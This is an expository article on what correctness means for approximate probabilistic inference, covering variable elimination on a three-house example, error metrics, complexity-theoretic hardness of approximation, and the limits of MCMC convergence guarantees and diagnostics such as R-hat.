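# What it means for an approximate inference algorithm to be correct

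## What is an inference algorithm supposed to compute?

Probabilistic inference means calculating how likely each possible state of something unknown is, given some data and a set of assumptions about how the data arise. For example, a program might use a patient's symptoms to calculate the probability of a disease, and cosmologists use satellite measurements of ancient light to estimate the expansion rate of the universe. The assumptions and data determine the answer, but computing it exactly often takes far too long, so many programs compute an approximation that is meant to be close. The usual standard for a correct program, that it returns the right answer, doesn't fit these programs, so several other standards are in use.

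The assumptions take the form of a *model*, a joint probability distribution over the unknown quantities and the data. Modellers usually write it as a product of two pieces. The *prior*, p(θ), gives the probability of each possible setting θ of the unknowns before any data arrive. The *likelihood*, p(y | θ), gives the probability of the data y if θ is the true setting. Bayes' rule combines them:

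p(θ | y) = p(y | θ) p(θ) / p(y)

The left-hand side is the *posterior*, the distribution of the unknowns given the observed data. The denominator p(y) is the *evidence*, or normalising constant, often written Z. It is the sum of the numerator over every possible θ, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. (Some textbooks use "evidence" for the observations themselves, which is a steady source of confusion.)

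With fifteen unknowns, the posterior is a fifteen-dimensional distribution, and users rarely want all of it. They want summaries, such as a *marginal*, which is the probability distribution of a single variable with the others summed out. Martin, Frazier and Robert (2021) point out in *Approximating Bayes in the 21st Century* that the main quantities of Bayesian analysis, including estimates, predictions and model comparisons, are all averages under some distribution. An inference algorithm is a procedure for computing such averages.

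### Three variables in a triangle

A model with three unknowns is small enough to work out by hand. In this example, any of three houses on a street may have lost power, and each has a variable that is yes if its power is out and no otherwise. The model gives each pair of variables weight w if they are equal and 1 if they differ. When w is above 1, the houses tend to lose power together. Someone then calls from the first house, and such a call is twice as likely if the power there is out. The first variable therefore gets an extra weight of 2 for yes and 1 for no. The pair weights act as the prior and the extra weight as the likelihood. The weight of a state is the product of its three pair weights and the extra weight.

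| First | Second | Third | Weight | At w = 3 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 2w³ | 54 | 0.500 |
| yes | yes | no | 2w | 6 | 0.056 |
| yes | no | yes | 2w | 6 | 0.056 |
| yes | no | no | 2w | 6 | 0.056 |
| no | yes | yes | w | 3 | 0.028 |
| no | yes | no | w | 3 | 0.028 |
| no | no | yes | w | 3 | 0.028 |
| no | no | no | w³ | 27 | 0.250 |

At w = 3 the weights add up to 108, which is Z for this model. If the call had probability 0.8 with the power out and 0.4 with it on, the probability of the data would be 0.6, and 108 is that probability multiplied by a constant. The constant cancels when we divide each weight by Z.

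The four states with first = yes have a total weight of 72, so P(first = yes) = 72/108 = 2/3. The four with second = yes have a total weight of 54 + 6 + 3 + 3 = 66, so P(second = yes) = 66/108 ≈ 0.611, and by symmetry the third variable has the same marginal. P(first = yes) is 2/3 for every value of w. Reversing all three variables leaves every pair weight unchanged, so the links alone would make yes and no equally likely, and only the 2-to-1 weight changes that. This makes the first variable a useful check on approximate methods, since any departure from 2/3 is the method's error. For the second variable, the probability of yes is (2w² + 4)/(3w² + 9), which rises from 1/2 at w = 1 towards 2/3 as the links grow stronger.

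Computing the weight of any one state takes three multiplications, and even in much larger models it takes little computation. Computing Z takes far more, because Z is a sum over every state, and n yes/no variables have 2ⁿ states.

### What an exact algorithm does

*Exact inference* means computing the posterior or a marginal with no error beyond rounding. One way to do this is to list all the states, as in the table. A better way is *variable elimination*, which the textbook section *Exact Probabilistic Inference* derives from the rule that xy + xz = x(y + z). A factor that does not involve the variable being summed can move outside the sum, so the program doesn't have to multiply by it in every term.

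On the triangle, with P(second = yes) as the query, the algorithm begins by summing out the third variable. Two pair weights involve that variable. They collapse into one new table over the first and second variables, with the entry 3·3 + 1·1 = 10 where those two are equal and 3·1 + 1·3 = 6 where they differ. The third variable is now gone. Next the algorithm sums out the first variable, multiplying its own weight, its pair weight with the second variable and the new table:

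- for second = yes: 2·3·10 + 1·1·6 = 66
- for second = no: 2·1·6 + 1·3·10 = 42

Dividing 66 by 66 + 42 gives 0.611 again.

Variable elimination is correct in the ordinary sense because it always halts and gives the same result as enumeration on every input. It halts because each round removes one of finitely many variables, and its result matches because each step only rearranges a sum. The order of elimination can greatly affect the running time but not the answer. Since this argument covers every model, a user does not need to check the output against an enumeration that would be too slow to run.

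### Approximations, and how to measure their error

Four families of method take over where exact inference costs too much.

Sampling methods draw random states and estimate the probability of a property by the share of draws that have it. The most common kind, Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), draws states using a random walk whose long-run distribution is the posterior.

Variational inference chooses, from a family of simple distributions, the one closest to the posterior by some measure, and computes answers from it. This replaces an intractable sum with an optimisation problem that a computer can at least try to solve.

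In message passing, neighbouring variables exchange small tables of numbers until their estimated marginals stop changing. Belief propagation is the standard example. The procedure is exact when the links form a tree, but loops, including triangles, severely affect it, as *Understanding the Behavior of Belief Propagation* (2022) explains.

Neural methods train a network once, typically on many simulated cases, to output an approximate posterior for any new data in a single pass. In this approach, called *amortised* inference, the heavy computation happens before the user's data arrive.

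The literature's labels for these methods can mislead. Martin and colleagues follow the convention of calling MCMC "exact" because enough draws make its error as small as one likes, though they concede that the error may still matter after a very large number of draws. Gelman, Vehtari and colleagues (2020), in *Bayesian workflow*, similarly call a computation approximate if even unlimited computing time would not make its summaries exact. By that usage, an MCMC run that is far too short counts as exact, while an excellent variational fit counts as approximate. The textbook section *Probabilistic Inference* sorts approximate methods by what they guarantee, which is more useful for anyone who has to rely on the output. Some methods return an interval certain to contain the true probability. Others guarantee, for example, an error below 0.1 in 95 per cent of runs. The rest, including variational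 inference, are best-effort methods with no such guarantee.

Measuring how far an approximation is from the true distribution requires a distance between distributions. Three of the many possible distances recur in the theory of inference.

*Total variation distance* is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions p and q give to the same event. *KL divergence*, written KL(q‖p), is the average of log(q/p) under q. It is zero only when the two distributions are the same, and swapping q and p can change its value. *Wasserstein distance* is the least average distance that probability mass has to move to turn one distribution into the other, so it depends on how distance between outcomes is defined.

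Suppose a program approximates the triangle by ignoring the link between the second and third variables. With w = 3, it gets P(first = yes) = 2/3, which is exact, and P(second = yes) = 0.583 instead of 0.611. But it gives the second and third variables a probability of 0.625 of being equal, instead of 0.833. This gap of 0.208 is the largest for any event, so it is the total variation distance between the two joint distributions. It is also the Wasserstein distance, if distance means the number of variables that have to change. The KL divergence is 0.124 nats if the average is taken under the approximation and 0.105 nats if it is taken under the true distribution.

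The measures roughly agree there, but Gibbs and Su (2002), in *On choosing and bounding probability metrics*, cite an example in which they disagree completely. If the true distribution of a loss puts probability 0.99 on 0 and 0.01 on 100, and the approximation puts everything on 0, the total variation distance is only 0.01. The Wasserstein distance is 1, which is also the amount by which the approximation underestimates the expected loss. KL divergence is about 0.01 in one direction and infinite in the other, because the approximation gives zero probability to a loss of 100. If the loss is instead a million with probability one in a million, the total variation distance falls to one millionth while the Wasserstein distance stays at 1.

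Conversely, the Wasserstein distance can be small while total variation is large. *Quantitative bounds for Markov chain convergence* (2011) describes a sequence of densities on the interval from 0 to 1 that oscillate faster and faster around the uniform density. Mass has to move less and less far to make them uniform, so the Wasserstein distance goes to zero, but total variation stays at about 0.32. A theorem that an error is small is therefore of little use unless one knows which distance it refers to and whether that distance tracks anything the user cares about.

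### Three claims that "correct" can run together

Go back to the program that printed 0.583. Three quite different histories could lie behind that number. The modeller may have left out a link that exists on the actual street. The algorithm may drop the link on purpose, to save time. Or the model and the algorithm are both fine, and a programmer wrote a loop that stops one pair too early. The output is identical each time, but a different claim has failed:

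- that the model fits the world,
- that the algorithm computes what the model implies,
- that the code implements the algorithm.

Engineers who simulate physical systems have separate names for checking the model, the algorithm and the program. The National Research Council's *Assessing the Reliability of Complex Models* (2012) defines validation as comparing the model with reality, solution verification as measuring how accurately the algorithm solves the model's equations, and code verification as establishing whether the program carries out the intended algorithm. These distinctions also apply to inference with little change.

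Philosophers have disagreed about whether the claims separate so cleanly in practice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013) recounts an argument by Roman Frigg and Julian Reiss that simulation raises no new problems of knowledge. They consider whether a model is appropriate to be an old question about modelling, and whether the computer has solved the model's equations to be a question for mathematics. Eric Winsberg replied that having to face all the difficulties at once is new.

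Working statisticians' experience partly supports Winsberg. Gelman and colleagues warn that with real data, faults in the model and faults in the computation can combine so that nobody can tell which is causing the trouble. A participant in the focus group behind *All About That Bayes* (2026) describes the typical case, which no choice of algorithm can fix: a researcher makes a wrong assumption about how the data arose, the sampler can't handle the shape of the resulting distribution, and strange errors come out.

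Faults that produce no error message are worse. Jarma, Dall and colleagues (2026) note in *Software Testing Meets Bayesian Workflow* that ordinary coding mistakes can yield a wrong posterior with a plausible mean and a believable histogram. If someone types the weights of the first variable as 1 and 2 instead of 2 and 1, variable elimination returns P(first = yes) = 1/3, which is correct for the model as typed. The mistake is that the program encodes a different model from the one the user had in mind, and Gelman and colleagues say that convergence diagnostics do not protect against it.

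So the distinction is hard to apply to a misbehaving program, but it is still needed to understand a theorem. A guarantee for an inference algorithm normally concerns only the middle claim, and it holds whether the model is good or bad.

Gelman and colleagues also mention that an approximate algorithm can be regarded as an exact algorithm for an approximate model. On this view, the program that ignores a link gives the right answer for a different street. This description is fair and sometimes helpful, but it is far too lenient as a standard of correctness because it lets us choose the model after seeing the answer. The middle claim therefore has content only if somebody fixes the model beforehand.

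### Four questions to put to a guarantee

An inference algorithm's error depends on which quantity is being estimated. The shortcut on the triangle was exact for the first variable, off by 0.028 for the second, and off by 0.208 for the agreement between the second and the third. The National Research Council makes the same point about simulations. An estimate of numerical error is useful only in relation to a specified quantity, because a computation can get the average stress in a component right and the maximum stress wrong.

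A definition of correctness should specify how much computation the algorithm is allowed. "Exact in the limit" guarantees the exact answer only with unlimited computation, which no real run has. Halving the error of a sampling estimate takes four times as many independent draws, according to the course notes *MCMC and Variational Inference* (2026), and the draws of a Markov chain are not independent.

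An inference algorithm's error guarantees hold only under certain conditions. For example, the usual error rate for sampling requires the quantity being estimated to have finite variance and, for MCMC, the chain to have converged.

A user may not be able to tell from the output whether a condition holds. The same course notes say that nobody can ever prove that an MCMC run has converged, although failures to converge are often visible.

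Variable elimination does very well on three of these. It computes any marginal the user asks for, it needs only a finite model with the weights written out, and it is proved correct, so only the code needs checking. Its weakness is the amount of computation. The only guarantee is that it finishes in a finite number of steps, which can be more than any computer will ever perform.

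## Can any fast algorithm promise an answer close to the right one?

Variable elimination can take a long time, and complexity theorists, who study how much computation a problem needs, have strong reasons to doubt that any fast algorithm could replace it. They call an algorithm fast if it runs in *polynomial time*, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input. By that standard, fast exact inference is almost certainly impossible in general, and so is fast approximate inference with a guaranteed bound on its error.

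The main results concern *Bayesian networks*, a common way of writing down a model. Each variable has arrows from the variables it directly depends on, called its *parents*, and a table of its probabilities for every setting of those parents. The joint probability of a state is the product of the matching table entries.

### From a logic puzzle to a network

The *satisfiability* problem is to decide whether any setting of n yes/no variables makes a given logical formula true. Checking one setting is quick, but there are 2ⁿ of them. A fast algorithm for satisfiability would yield a fast algorithm for every problem whose solutions are quick to check, a class called NP. A problem is *NP-hard* if a fast algorithm for it would have the same consequence. Most complexity theorists believe that no NP-hard problem has a fast algorithm, a conjecture written P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved it.

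Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard. It is hard because a network can encode a satisfiability problem, as *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Huggins, 2013) explains. *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Kwisthout, 2016) gives a small example, using the formula "not (x₁ or x₂), and not x₃". Each of the three variables becomes a fair coin with no parents. Each "and", "or" and "not" becomes another variable whose probability table follows the rule for that word, so all its entries are 0 or 1. The last of these variables, V, is true exactly when the whole formula is true.

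Only one of the eight settings satisfies the formula here (all three false), so P(V = true) = 1/8. With n variables, this probability is the number of satisfying settings divided by 2ⁿ, so it is above zero only if the formula has a solution. The network is not much larger than the formula, so a fast exact algorithm for inference would also be a fast algorithm for satisfiability.

### Absolute and relative error

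An approximate answer may be easier to get. Let p be the true probability and q the program's output. The output has *absolute error* at most ε if q lies between p − ε and p + ε. It has *relative error* at most ε if q lies between p/(1 + ε) and p(1 + ε). If the true probability is 0.001 and the output is 0.009, the absolute error is only 0.008, but the relative error is 8 because the output is nine times the true probability.

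A relative guarantee is hard to meet because it requires q to be zero exactly when p is zero. An algorithm with any such guarantee, however loose, could therefore be used to decide whether V can be true.

When no variables have been observed, a sampling algorithm can easily bound its absolute error. It draws complete states of the network, sampling each variable after its parents. By a standard inequality, 50,000 draws give an estimate within 0.01 of the true value with probability at least 95 per cent, however large the network is.

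In 1993 Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved that once data are observed, approximating a posterior probability is NP-hard for every absolute error below 0.5. Kwisthout notes that this holds even with only one observed variable and at most three parents per variable. An error of at most 0.5 is trivial to guarantee, because a program can always print 0.5. Unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee a smaller error on every network.

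A small addition to the example shows why. Connect V to a warning light that always comes on when V is true and comes on by mistake one time in a thousand when V is false. Someone reports that the light is on. Bayes' rule gives

P(V = true | light on) = 0.125 / (0.125 + 0.875 × 0.001) ≈ 0.993

For a formula with no solution, the same probability would be 0. Without the light, the probabilities for the two kinds of formula could be 0 and almost 0, but with it they are 0 and almost 1. A program with an absolute error below 0.49 would therefore tell the two formulas apart, because it would print more than 0.50 for the first and less than 0.49 for the second. Longer formulas need a much lower rate of false alarms, well under 1/2ⁿ, but writing down such a small number takes only a few times n binary digits.

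Randomness does not help much. A fast algorithm that met the error bound only with high probability would still give fast randomised algorithms for all of NP, which Huggins regards as equally unlikely. The obvious sampling method can be very slow because it discards every draw that disagrees with the data. With 50 variables, one satisfying setting and a negligible rate of false alarms, the light comes on in about one draw in 10¹⁵, and the method discards the rest. Dagum and Chavez (1993) point out in *Approximating Probabilistic Inference in Bayesian Belief Networks* that even likelihood weighting, a less wasteful sampling method, takes exponential time when the observations are rare.

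### Is approximating as hard as counting?

Since P(V = true) is the number of a formula's solutions divided by 2ⁿ, an exact algorithm would also count those solutions. Counting can be hard even where finding a solution is easy. For example, a formula without "not" is true when all its variables are true, but Roth (1993) proved in *On the Hardness of Approximate Reasoning* that counting the solutions of such formulas is intractable. He found that approximating the count is also intractable for most of the restricted kinds of formula he studied.

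Relative approximation is NP-hard, but most likely easier than exact counting if the algorithm may occasionally fail. Chakraborty, Meel and Vardi (2019), in *On the Hardness of Probabilistic Inference Relaxations*, cite a 1986 result by Jerrum, Valiant and Vazirani that a randomised algorithm can get within any chosen factor of the count, with high probability, if it can call a satisfiability solver a modest number of times. Exact counting is probably much harder, since a fast way to count would also solve a whole hierarchy of problems that seem to lie beyond NP. Huggins's summary of Roth's work, that relative approximation is as hard as exact counting, is therefore too strong for algorithms that may occasionally fail.

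The difference matters in practice because satisfiability solvers have become very good. According to Chakraborty and colleagues, counting programs of this kind now handle formulas with almost a million variables. These programs guarantee a bound on the error but not on the running time, because a solver may take exponentially long on some formulas.

### When guarantees come back

The warning-light network is unusual because it has tangled connections, tables full of zeros and ones, and an observation that may be extremely rare. Fast algorithms can have accuracy guarantees on networks that lack some of these features.

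Exact inference depends on the network's connections, because they determine how large the new tables in variable elimination become. The *treewidth* of a network is the number of variables in the largest new table under the best elimination order. It is 1 for a chain, 2 for the triangle of houses and k for a square grid with k variables on each side. With yes/no variables, the largest new table has 1,024 entries when the treewidth is 10 and about 10³⁰ when it is 100.

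For networks of small treewidth, the running time grows only in proportion to the size of the network. Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag (2010) showed in *The Necessity of Bounded Treewidth for Efficient Inference in Bayesian Networks* that the running time of any algorithm accepting arbitrary networks must be close to exponential in the treewidth. Their proof assumes that satisfiability takes exponential time, a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. It leaves open whether an algorithm could exploit some other feature of a special class of networks, such as being drawable on a page without crossing connections.

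The difficulty of approximation depends more on the numbers in the tables. Dagum and Luby (1997), in *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian Inference*, traced the hardness to conditional probabilities arbitrarily close to 0. A network's *local variance bound* measures how extreme its probabilities are. Each value of each variable has a ratio, which is the highest probability its table gives that value as the parents vary, divided by the lowest. The bound is the largest of these ratios. An "and" variable has an infinite ratio, because its probability of being true is 1 for one setting of the parents and 0 for the others. Small probabilities are not a problem by themselves. For example, a disease with a probability between 0.0001 and 0.0003, depending on the parents, has a ratio of only 3.

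If the local variance bound is modest and there are few observed variables, Dagum and Luby's randomised algorithm achieves any chosen relative error in polynomial time. With many observed variables, the problem is NP-hard again for every local variance bound above 1, presumably because many weak clues can together have the same effect as a strict logical rule.

Kwisthout collected results of this type by asking which quantities must stay small for a fast randomised algorithm to exist. The results for a posterior probability with a fixed absolute error below 0.5 include the following.

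| What stays small, besides the error | Fast randomised algorithm? |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | No |
| Number of parents and number of observed variables | No |
| Local variance bound | No |
| Local variance bound and number of observed variables | Yes |
| Rarity of the observed data | Yes |
| Dependence value | Yes |

The answer "no" assumes that fast randomised algorithms cannot solve every problem in NP. Dagum and Chavez's *dependence value* measures the total strength of the dependencies by multiplying the ratios of all the variables instead of taking the largest. When this value is small, approximation is fast, but they proved that exact inference is still NP-hard.

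Kwisthout's own table lists a posterior probability that is not too small as sufficient for fast approximation. That entry looks wrong, so the table above omits it. Suppose the query about the warning light becomes "V is true or a separate fair coin lands heads". The answer is 0.5 if the formula has no solution and nearly 1 if it has one. The answer is never small, but an algorithm with error below 0.2 would still decide whether the formula has a solution. Kwisthout's condition is sufficient only if the program can already draw samples from the posterior, which is the hard part.

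These conditions also differ in whether a user can check them. A user can read the local variance bound from the tables. For an elimination order, the user can work out how large its tables will get before the program fills them in. The number of draws that simple sampling needs is much harder to know, because it depends on the probability being estimated. Dagum and Chavez note that even determining whether this number is finite is NP-hard.

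### A dispute in cognitive science

Many cognitive scientists model perception, language learning and reasoning about other people as Bayesian inference. Critics object that brains cannot solve NP-hard problems in the time available, and a common answer is that brains approximate. Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij dispute this answer in their letter *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure*. They agree that minds probably use rough and ready algorithms, but argue that "approximation by itself cannot guarantee tractability".

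Finding the *most probable explanation*, the joint setting of all the hypotheses that has the highest probability given the observations, is NP-hard. So is finding a setting whose probability is close to the highest. Abdelbar, Hedetniemi and Hedetniemi proved in *Complexity of approximating MAPs for belief networks with bounded probabilities* that both problems stay NP-hard even when extreme probabilities are excluded, the sort of restriction that makes single posterior probabilities easy to approximate.

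The letter acknowledges, in the modellers' favour, that people who implement such algorithms may find that they run quickly and perform well. Dechter and Rish (2003) similarly observe that in automated reasoning generally, guaranteeing a bound on the error is NP-hard, but some approximation strategies work well in practice.

Both sides can be right, because a hardness theorem is about all inputs. It implies that every fast algorithm fails on some network, but it doesn't show how common such networks are or whether a brain ever encounters one. If the situations people face produce networks of small treewidth, for example, that restriction makes the problem tractable, and even exact inference would be fast. The letter recommends stating and testing a restriction like this one.

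The letter makes the stronger case about what modellers may claim. A model that applies to any network must cover the hard ones, and speed on the networks someone happened to try is no evidence about the rest. Speed also doesn't show that the answers are close, since for a large network there is often no exact answer available for comparison. Chakraborty and colleagues suggest that methods with bad worst cases may succeed in practice because the inputs belong to an easier class or because the application didn't need the guarantee. They think the question needs more investigation.

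### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has mostly extended the hardness results. *On the Hardness of Approximating Distributions with Tractable Probabilistic Models* (2025) proves that it is NP-hard to approximate a difficult model, within a bounded total variation distance, by a compact one that allows fast exact marginals. Such an approximation would be one way around the earlier results. Checking a given approximation is not easy either. *Algorithms and Hardness for Estimating Statistical Similarity* (2025) shows that it is NP-hard to estimate the overlap between two Bayesian networks (one minus their total variation distance) within a constant factor.

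*Polynomial-Time Relational Probabilistic Inference in Open Universes* (2025) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for certain well-defined classes of problem. The classes are ordered by how much computation they require, and users do not know in advance where their problem falls. The paper compares them to someone running a satisfiability solver.

The biggest advance concerns exact counting. In November 2026, the AI company Anthropic published a computer-checked proof of the conjecture VP ≠ VNP, and OpenAI released another proof the same day. The conjecture concerns the *permanent*, a sum over all the ways to pair the rows of a square table with its columns. *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, explains that computing the permanent using only additions and multiplications takes more than polynomially many of these operations. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine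 in my kitchen*, describes the conjecture as a warm-up for P ≠ NP.

The normalising constant of a suitable model is a permanent, and variable elimination only adds and multiplies until its final division. The theorem therefore implies that for some models, no exact algorithm of this kind runs in polynomial time, whether or not P = NP. But it does not cover approximation or algorithms that use other operations, and nobody knows yet whether one of those could count in polynomial time. The case against fast approximate inference still depends on the assumption that P ≠ NP.

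### What a guarantee has to give up

Under that assumption, no algorithm can be fast, work on every network and keep its error below a fixed limit. An approximate algorithm can be "correct" only in a narrower sense, in which it handles fewer inputs, may take longer or guarantees less. Requiring small treewidth or a small local variance bound restricts the inputs. A sampler that is exact in the limit works on far more models but has no guaranteed time limit, and detecting whether it has come close enough is also a hard problem.

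*Bounded conditioning*, a method by Horvitz, Suermondt and Cooper, computes an interval that is certain to contain the posterior probability and narrows it as computation continues. A user who stops early still gets a correct interval, but it may be too wide to be useful, such as 0.1 to 0.9.

A weaker guarantee can also be almost as useful. Many decisions depend only on whether a probability is above some threshold, such as 20 per cent. Chakraborty and colleagues proved that answering this yes/no question is about as hard as counting, because the true value may be very close to the threshold. They then allowed either answer whenever the true value lies between roughly a quarter of the threshold and the threshold itself, here between 5 and 20 per cent. A randomised algorithm then needs only a few calls to a satisfiability solver, and the number depends only on how often the user will accept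 a wrong answer.

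## What does convergence in the limit promise after a finite run?

Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) samples by a random walk. The walk is a *Markov chain*, which means that the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one. It follows the posterior only in the long run, but every real run stops, and for most models nobody knows how large the error is then.

### Building the chain

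The Metropolis-Hastings algorithm can build such a chain for almost any model. Each step goes as follows:

1. From the current state s, propose a new state t at random, using any convenient rule.
2. Divide the weight of t by the weight of s. If the rule proposes t from s more often than s from t, or less often, multiply by a factor that corrects for this.
3. Move to t with a probability equal to the result, or with certainty if the result is above 1. Otherwise stay at s and count it again.

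The algorithm only needs ratios of weights, so Z cancels and the program never has to compute it.

Take the triangle of houses at w = 3, with a rule that picks one house at random and proposes to reverse its state. All-no has weight 27, and reversing the first house leads to a state of weight 6, so the program accepts that move with probability 6/27. It always accepts the opposite move. If the chain already follows the posterior, the probability of being at all-no and then making the move is

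27/108 × 1/3 × 6/27 = 1/54

and the probability of being at the other state and moving back is

6/108 × 1/3 × 1 = 1/54.

When the two flows are equal for every pair of states, the chain satisfies *detailed balance*. Each state then gains as much probability as it loses, so a step leaves the posterior unchanged. *General state space Markov chains and MCMC algorithms* (Roberts and Rosenthal, 2004) proves that Metropolis-Hastings satisfies detailed balance for any proposal rule.

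*Gibbs sampling* picks one variable and redraws it from its distribution given the current values of all the others. If every house is set to no and the program picks the first one, the weights are 27 for no and 6 for yes, so it draws yes with probability 6/33. Roberts and Rosenthal treat this as a special case of Metropolis-Hastings in which the program accepts every proposal.

### The convergence theorem

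A program that never moves also satisfies detailed balance, so detailed balance alone does not guarantee convergence. The chain also has to be *irreducible*, meaning that it can get from any state to any other in some number of steps. *Markov Chain Monte Carlo on Finite State Spaces* (Siems, 2019) gives an example in which Gibbs sampling fails this condition. In the example's model, two yes/no variables must differ. The sampler cannot get from (yes, no) to (no, yes), because changing either variable alone leads to a state of probability 0.

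The chain must also be *aperiodic*, which rules out fixed cycles. A chain that visits three states in rotation leaves the uniform distribution unchanged, but its starting state determines where it is at every later step. Roberts and Rosenthal say that periodic chains are rare in MCMC.

If a chain on finitely many states meets both conditions and leaves the posterior unchanged, its distribution converges to the posterior from every starting state. Siems proves this by imagining two copies of the chain. The first starts anywhere. The second starts with a draw from the posterior, so it follows the posterior at every later step too. For some number N, the chain can get from any state to any other in exactly N steps, with probability at least some ε above zero. In each block of N steps the copies therefore have a chance of at least ε of ending in the same state, and the probability that they have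 not met after k blocks is at most (1 − ε)ᵏ. Once they meet, the first copy can follow the second. Its distribution differs from the posterior by no more than the probability that they have not met yet, which gives

total variation error after t steps ≤ C × rᵗ

with r = (1 − ε)^(1/N), which is below 1, and C = 1/(1 − ε).

With infinitely many states, the theorem doesn't always provide a geometric rate, and the chain may not converge from some exceptional starting points. Roberts and Rosenthal describe a chain on the whole numbers, due to Charles Geyer, whose long-run distribution puts all its probability on 1. From any higher number x, the chain jumps to 1 with probability 1/x² and otherwise moves to x + 1. A run that starts at 2 has probability 1/2 of climbing forever.

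The error formula gives a finite-time guarantee only if the user knows C and r. In the proof, these constants depend on the probabilities of getting between all pairs of states, which are far too many to compute in a large model. *Quantitative convergence rates for reversible Markov chains via strong random times* (2019) gives formulas for both constants for certain chains that satisfy detailed balance, but the user must first prove that the chain tends to return to some central region and that its possible moves from different points in that region overlap. Jacob, O'Leary and Atchadé (2017), in *Unbiased Markov chain Monte Carlo with couplings*, note that finding a useful region can be hard even for experts.

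Theorists usually summarise a chain's speed by its *mixing time*, the number of steps it needs from the worst starting state to bring the total variation error down to 1/4 or less. The error then at least halves with each further mixing time, so it falls to 0.01 or less within seven mixing times.

### A thousand updates on the triangle

At w = 100, it is almost certain that either all three houses have lost power or none has. All-yes has probability 0.666, all-no has 0.333, and the other six states together have 0.0003. The probability that the first house has lost power is still 2/3.

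Suppose a Gibbs sampler starts at all-no and updates one randomly chosen house at a time. If it picks the first house, it draws yes with probability 200/1,000,200. If it picks either of the others, the probability is 100/1,000,100. On average, the sampler leaves all-no with probability 0.000133 per update, compared with 0.127 at w = 3. The probability that it never leaves in 1,000 updates is (1 − 0.000133)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.875, so about seven runs in eight give an estimate of 0 for a true probability of 2/3.

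With only eight states, C and r can be worked out. Only about 37 per cent of departures from all-no reach all-yes, and the rest soon return, so a crossing takes about 20,000 updates on average. The total variation error from this start is close to 0.67 × 0.999927ᵗ, and the mixing time is about 13,400 updates. A general bound in Roberts and Rosenthal, applied to blocks of three updates, guarantees an error of at most 1/4 after about 28,600 updates, roughly twice the mixing time. Good estimates take much longer than one mixing time. A standard error of 0.01 for the first house would take about 2,200 independent draws from the posterior, or about 61 million updates of this chain.

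Users who don't know the mixing time usually run several chains and compare them. The standard comparison is *R-hat*, which Andrew Gelman and Donald Rubin proposed in 1992. With n updates per run, average variance W within the runs, and variance V between the runs' averages, its original form is

R-hat = √( ((n − 1)/n × W + V) / W )

If the runs disagree, V is large and R-hat is well above 1. Values below about 1.01 usually count as good.

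When all the runs stay at all-no, W and V are both zero and R-hat is undefined, which at least warns a careful user. That warning disappears if even one run moves slightly. Suppose the first house is yes for a single update out of 1,000 in one of four runs, and the other three runs never move. Then W is 0.00025, V is 0.00000025, and R-hat is exactly 1.00, but the pooled estimate is 0.00025 instead of 0.667.

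Varied starting states help a great deal. If two runs start at all-yes and two at all-no, the two pairs will probably disagree completely. But choosing these starting states requires knowing where the high-probability states are. Four runs from randomly chosen states would all settle into the same high-probability state about one time in eight. R-hat can reveal that runs disagree, but agreement between them doesn't show that they have found all the high-probability states.

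### Can a better test detect convergence?

Bhatnagar, Bogdanov and Mossel (2018) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Estimating Convergence Time* that the difficulty affects every possible diagnostic. In their setting, the diagnostic receives the chain as a short program that computes the next state from the current one and some random bits. Such a program can describe a chain on 2¹⁰⁰ states, and its user may not know whether the chain mixes in 1,000 steps or 2⁵⁰.

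Several conditions make the test's task easier. It only has to distinguish a chain that is close to its long-run distribution by time t from one that is still far from it at a later time ct, and any answer is acceptable for chains in between. In two of the three settings, the test is also given a correct upper bound on the mixing time, and its running time may be polynomial in that bound.

| What the test must decide | At least as hard as | No harder than |
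|---|---|---|
| Convergence from one given starting state, with a known limit on the mixing time | SZK | AM and coAM |
| Convergence from every starting state, with a known limit on the mixing time | coNP | coAM |
| Convergence from every starting state, with no such limit | PSPACE | PSPACE |

SZK contains the problems for which a prover can convince a checker of the answer while revealing almost nothing else. Complexity theorists believe that some of these problems have no fast algorithm. AM and coAM contain the problems for which a powerful prover can convince a fast randomised checker that the answer is yes (AM) or no (coAM). Checking every starting state is harder because a chain may mix quickly from all but a few, and finding those few can amount to solving a satisfiability problem. The class coNP includes the problem of deciding that a logical formula has no solution, so a fast test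 that covers every starting state would imply P = NP. PSPACE contains every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

The gap between t and ct can be wide. Suppose that "close" means an error below 1/8, "far" means an error above 3/8, and the chain is certain to mix within a million steps. The hardness result for a given starting state then applies to a test for distinguishing a chain that is close by step 1,000 from one that is still far at step 70,000.

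Like the hardness results for inference, these concern the worst case, so a diagnostic may still work well on the chains that people use.

### Measuring the mixing time from a run

A slow but valid method does exist for chains with few states. *Mixing Time Estimation in Reversible Markov Chains from a Single Sample Path* (Hsu, Kontorovich and Szepesvári, 2015) gave the first procedure for computing, from one run, an interval that contains the mixing time with a chosen probability, such as 95 per cent. The procedure requires detailed balance but no prior knowledge of how fast the chain mixes. It estimates the transition probabilities by counting how often each state follows each other state. The accuracy of each estimate depends only on how often the run has visited that state, so a run that has missed some states produces a wide interval instead of a misleadingly narrow one.

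Hsu, Kontorovich and colleagues (2017), in an extended version with the same title, worked out how long the run has to be. The required length depends on the *relaxation time*, 1/(1 − r), which is about 13,600 updates for the triangle at w = 100. Their best estimator needs a run about as long as the relaxation time divided by the probability of the rarest state. For the triangle, that is about 410 million updates, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, to measure a mixing time of 13,400 updates.

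They also proved that no method can do much better in general. For some chains, the run must visit every state many times on average before anyone can estimate the mixing time accurately. But a program that can visit every state of a model could instead add up the states' weights and get the exact answer. The method is therefore more useful for a small process whose transition probabilities are unknown than for large-scale inference.

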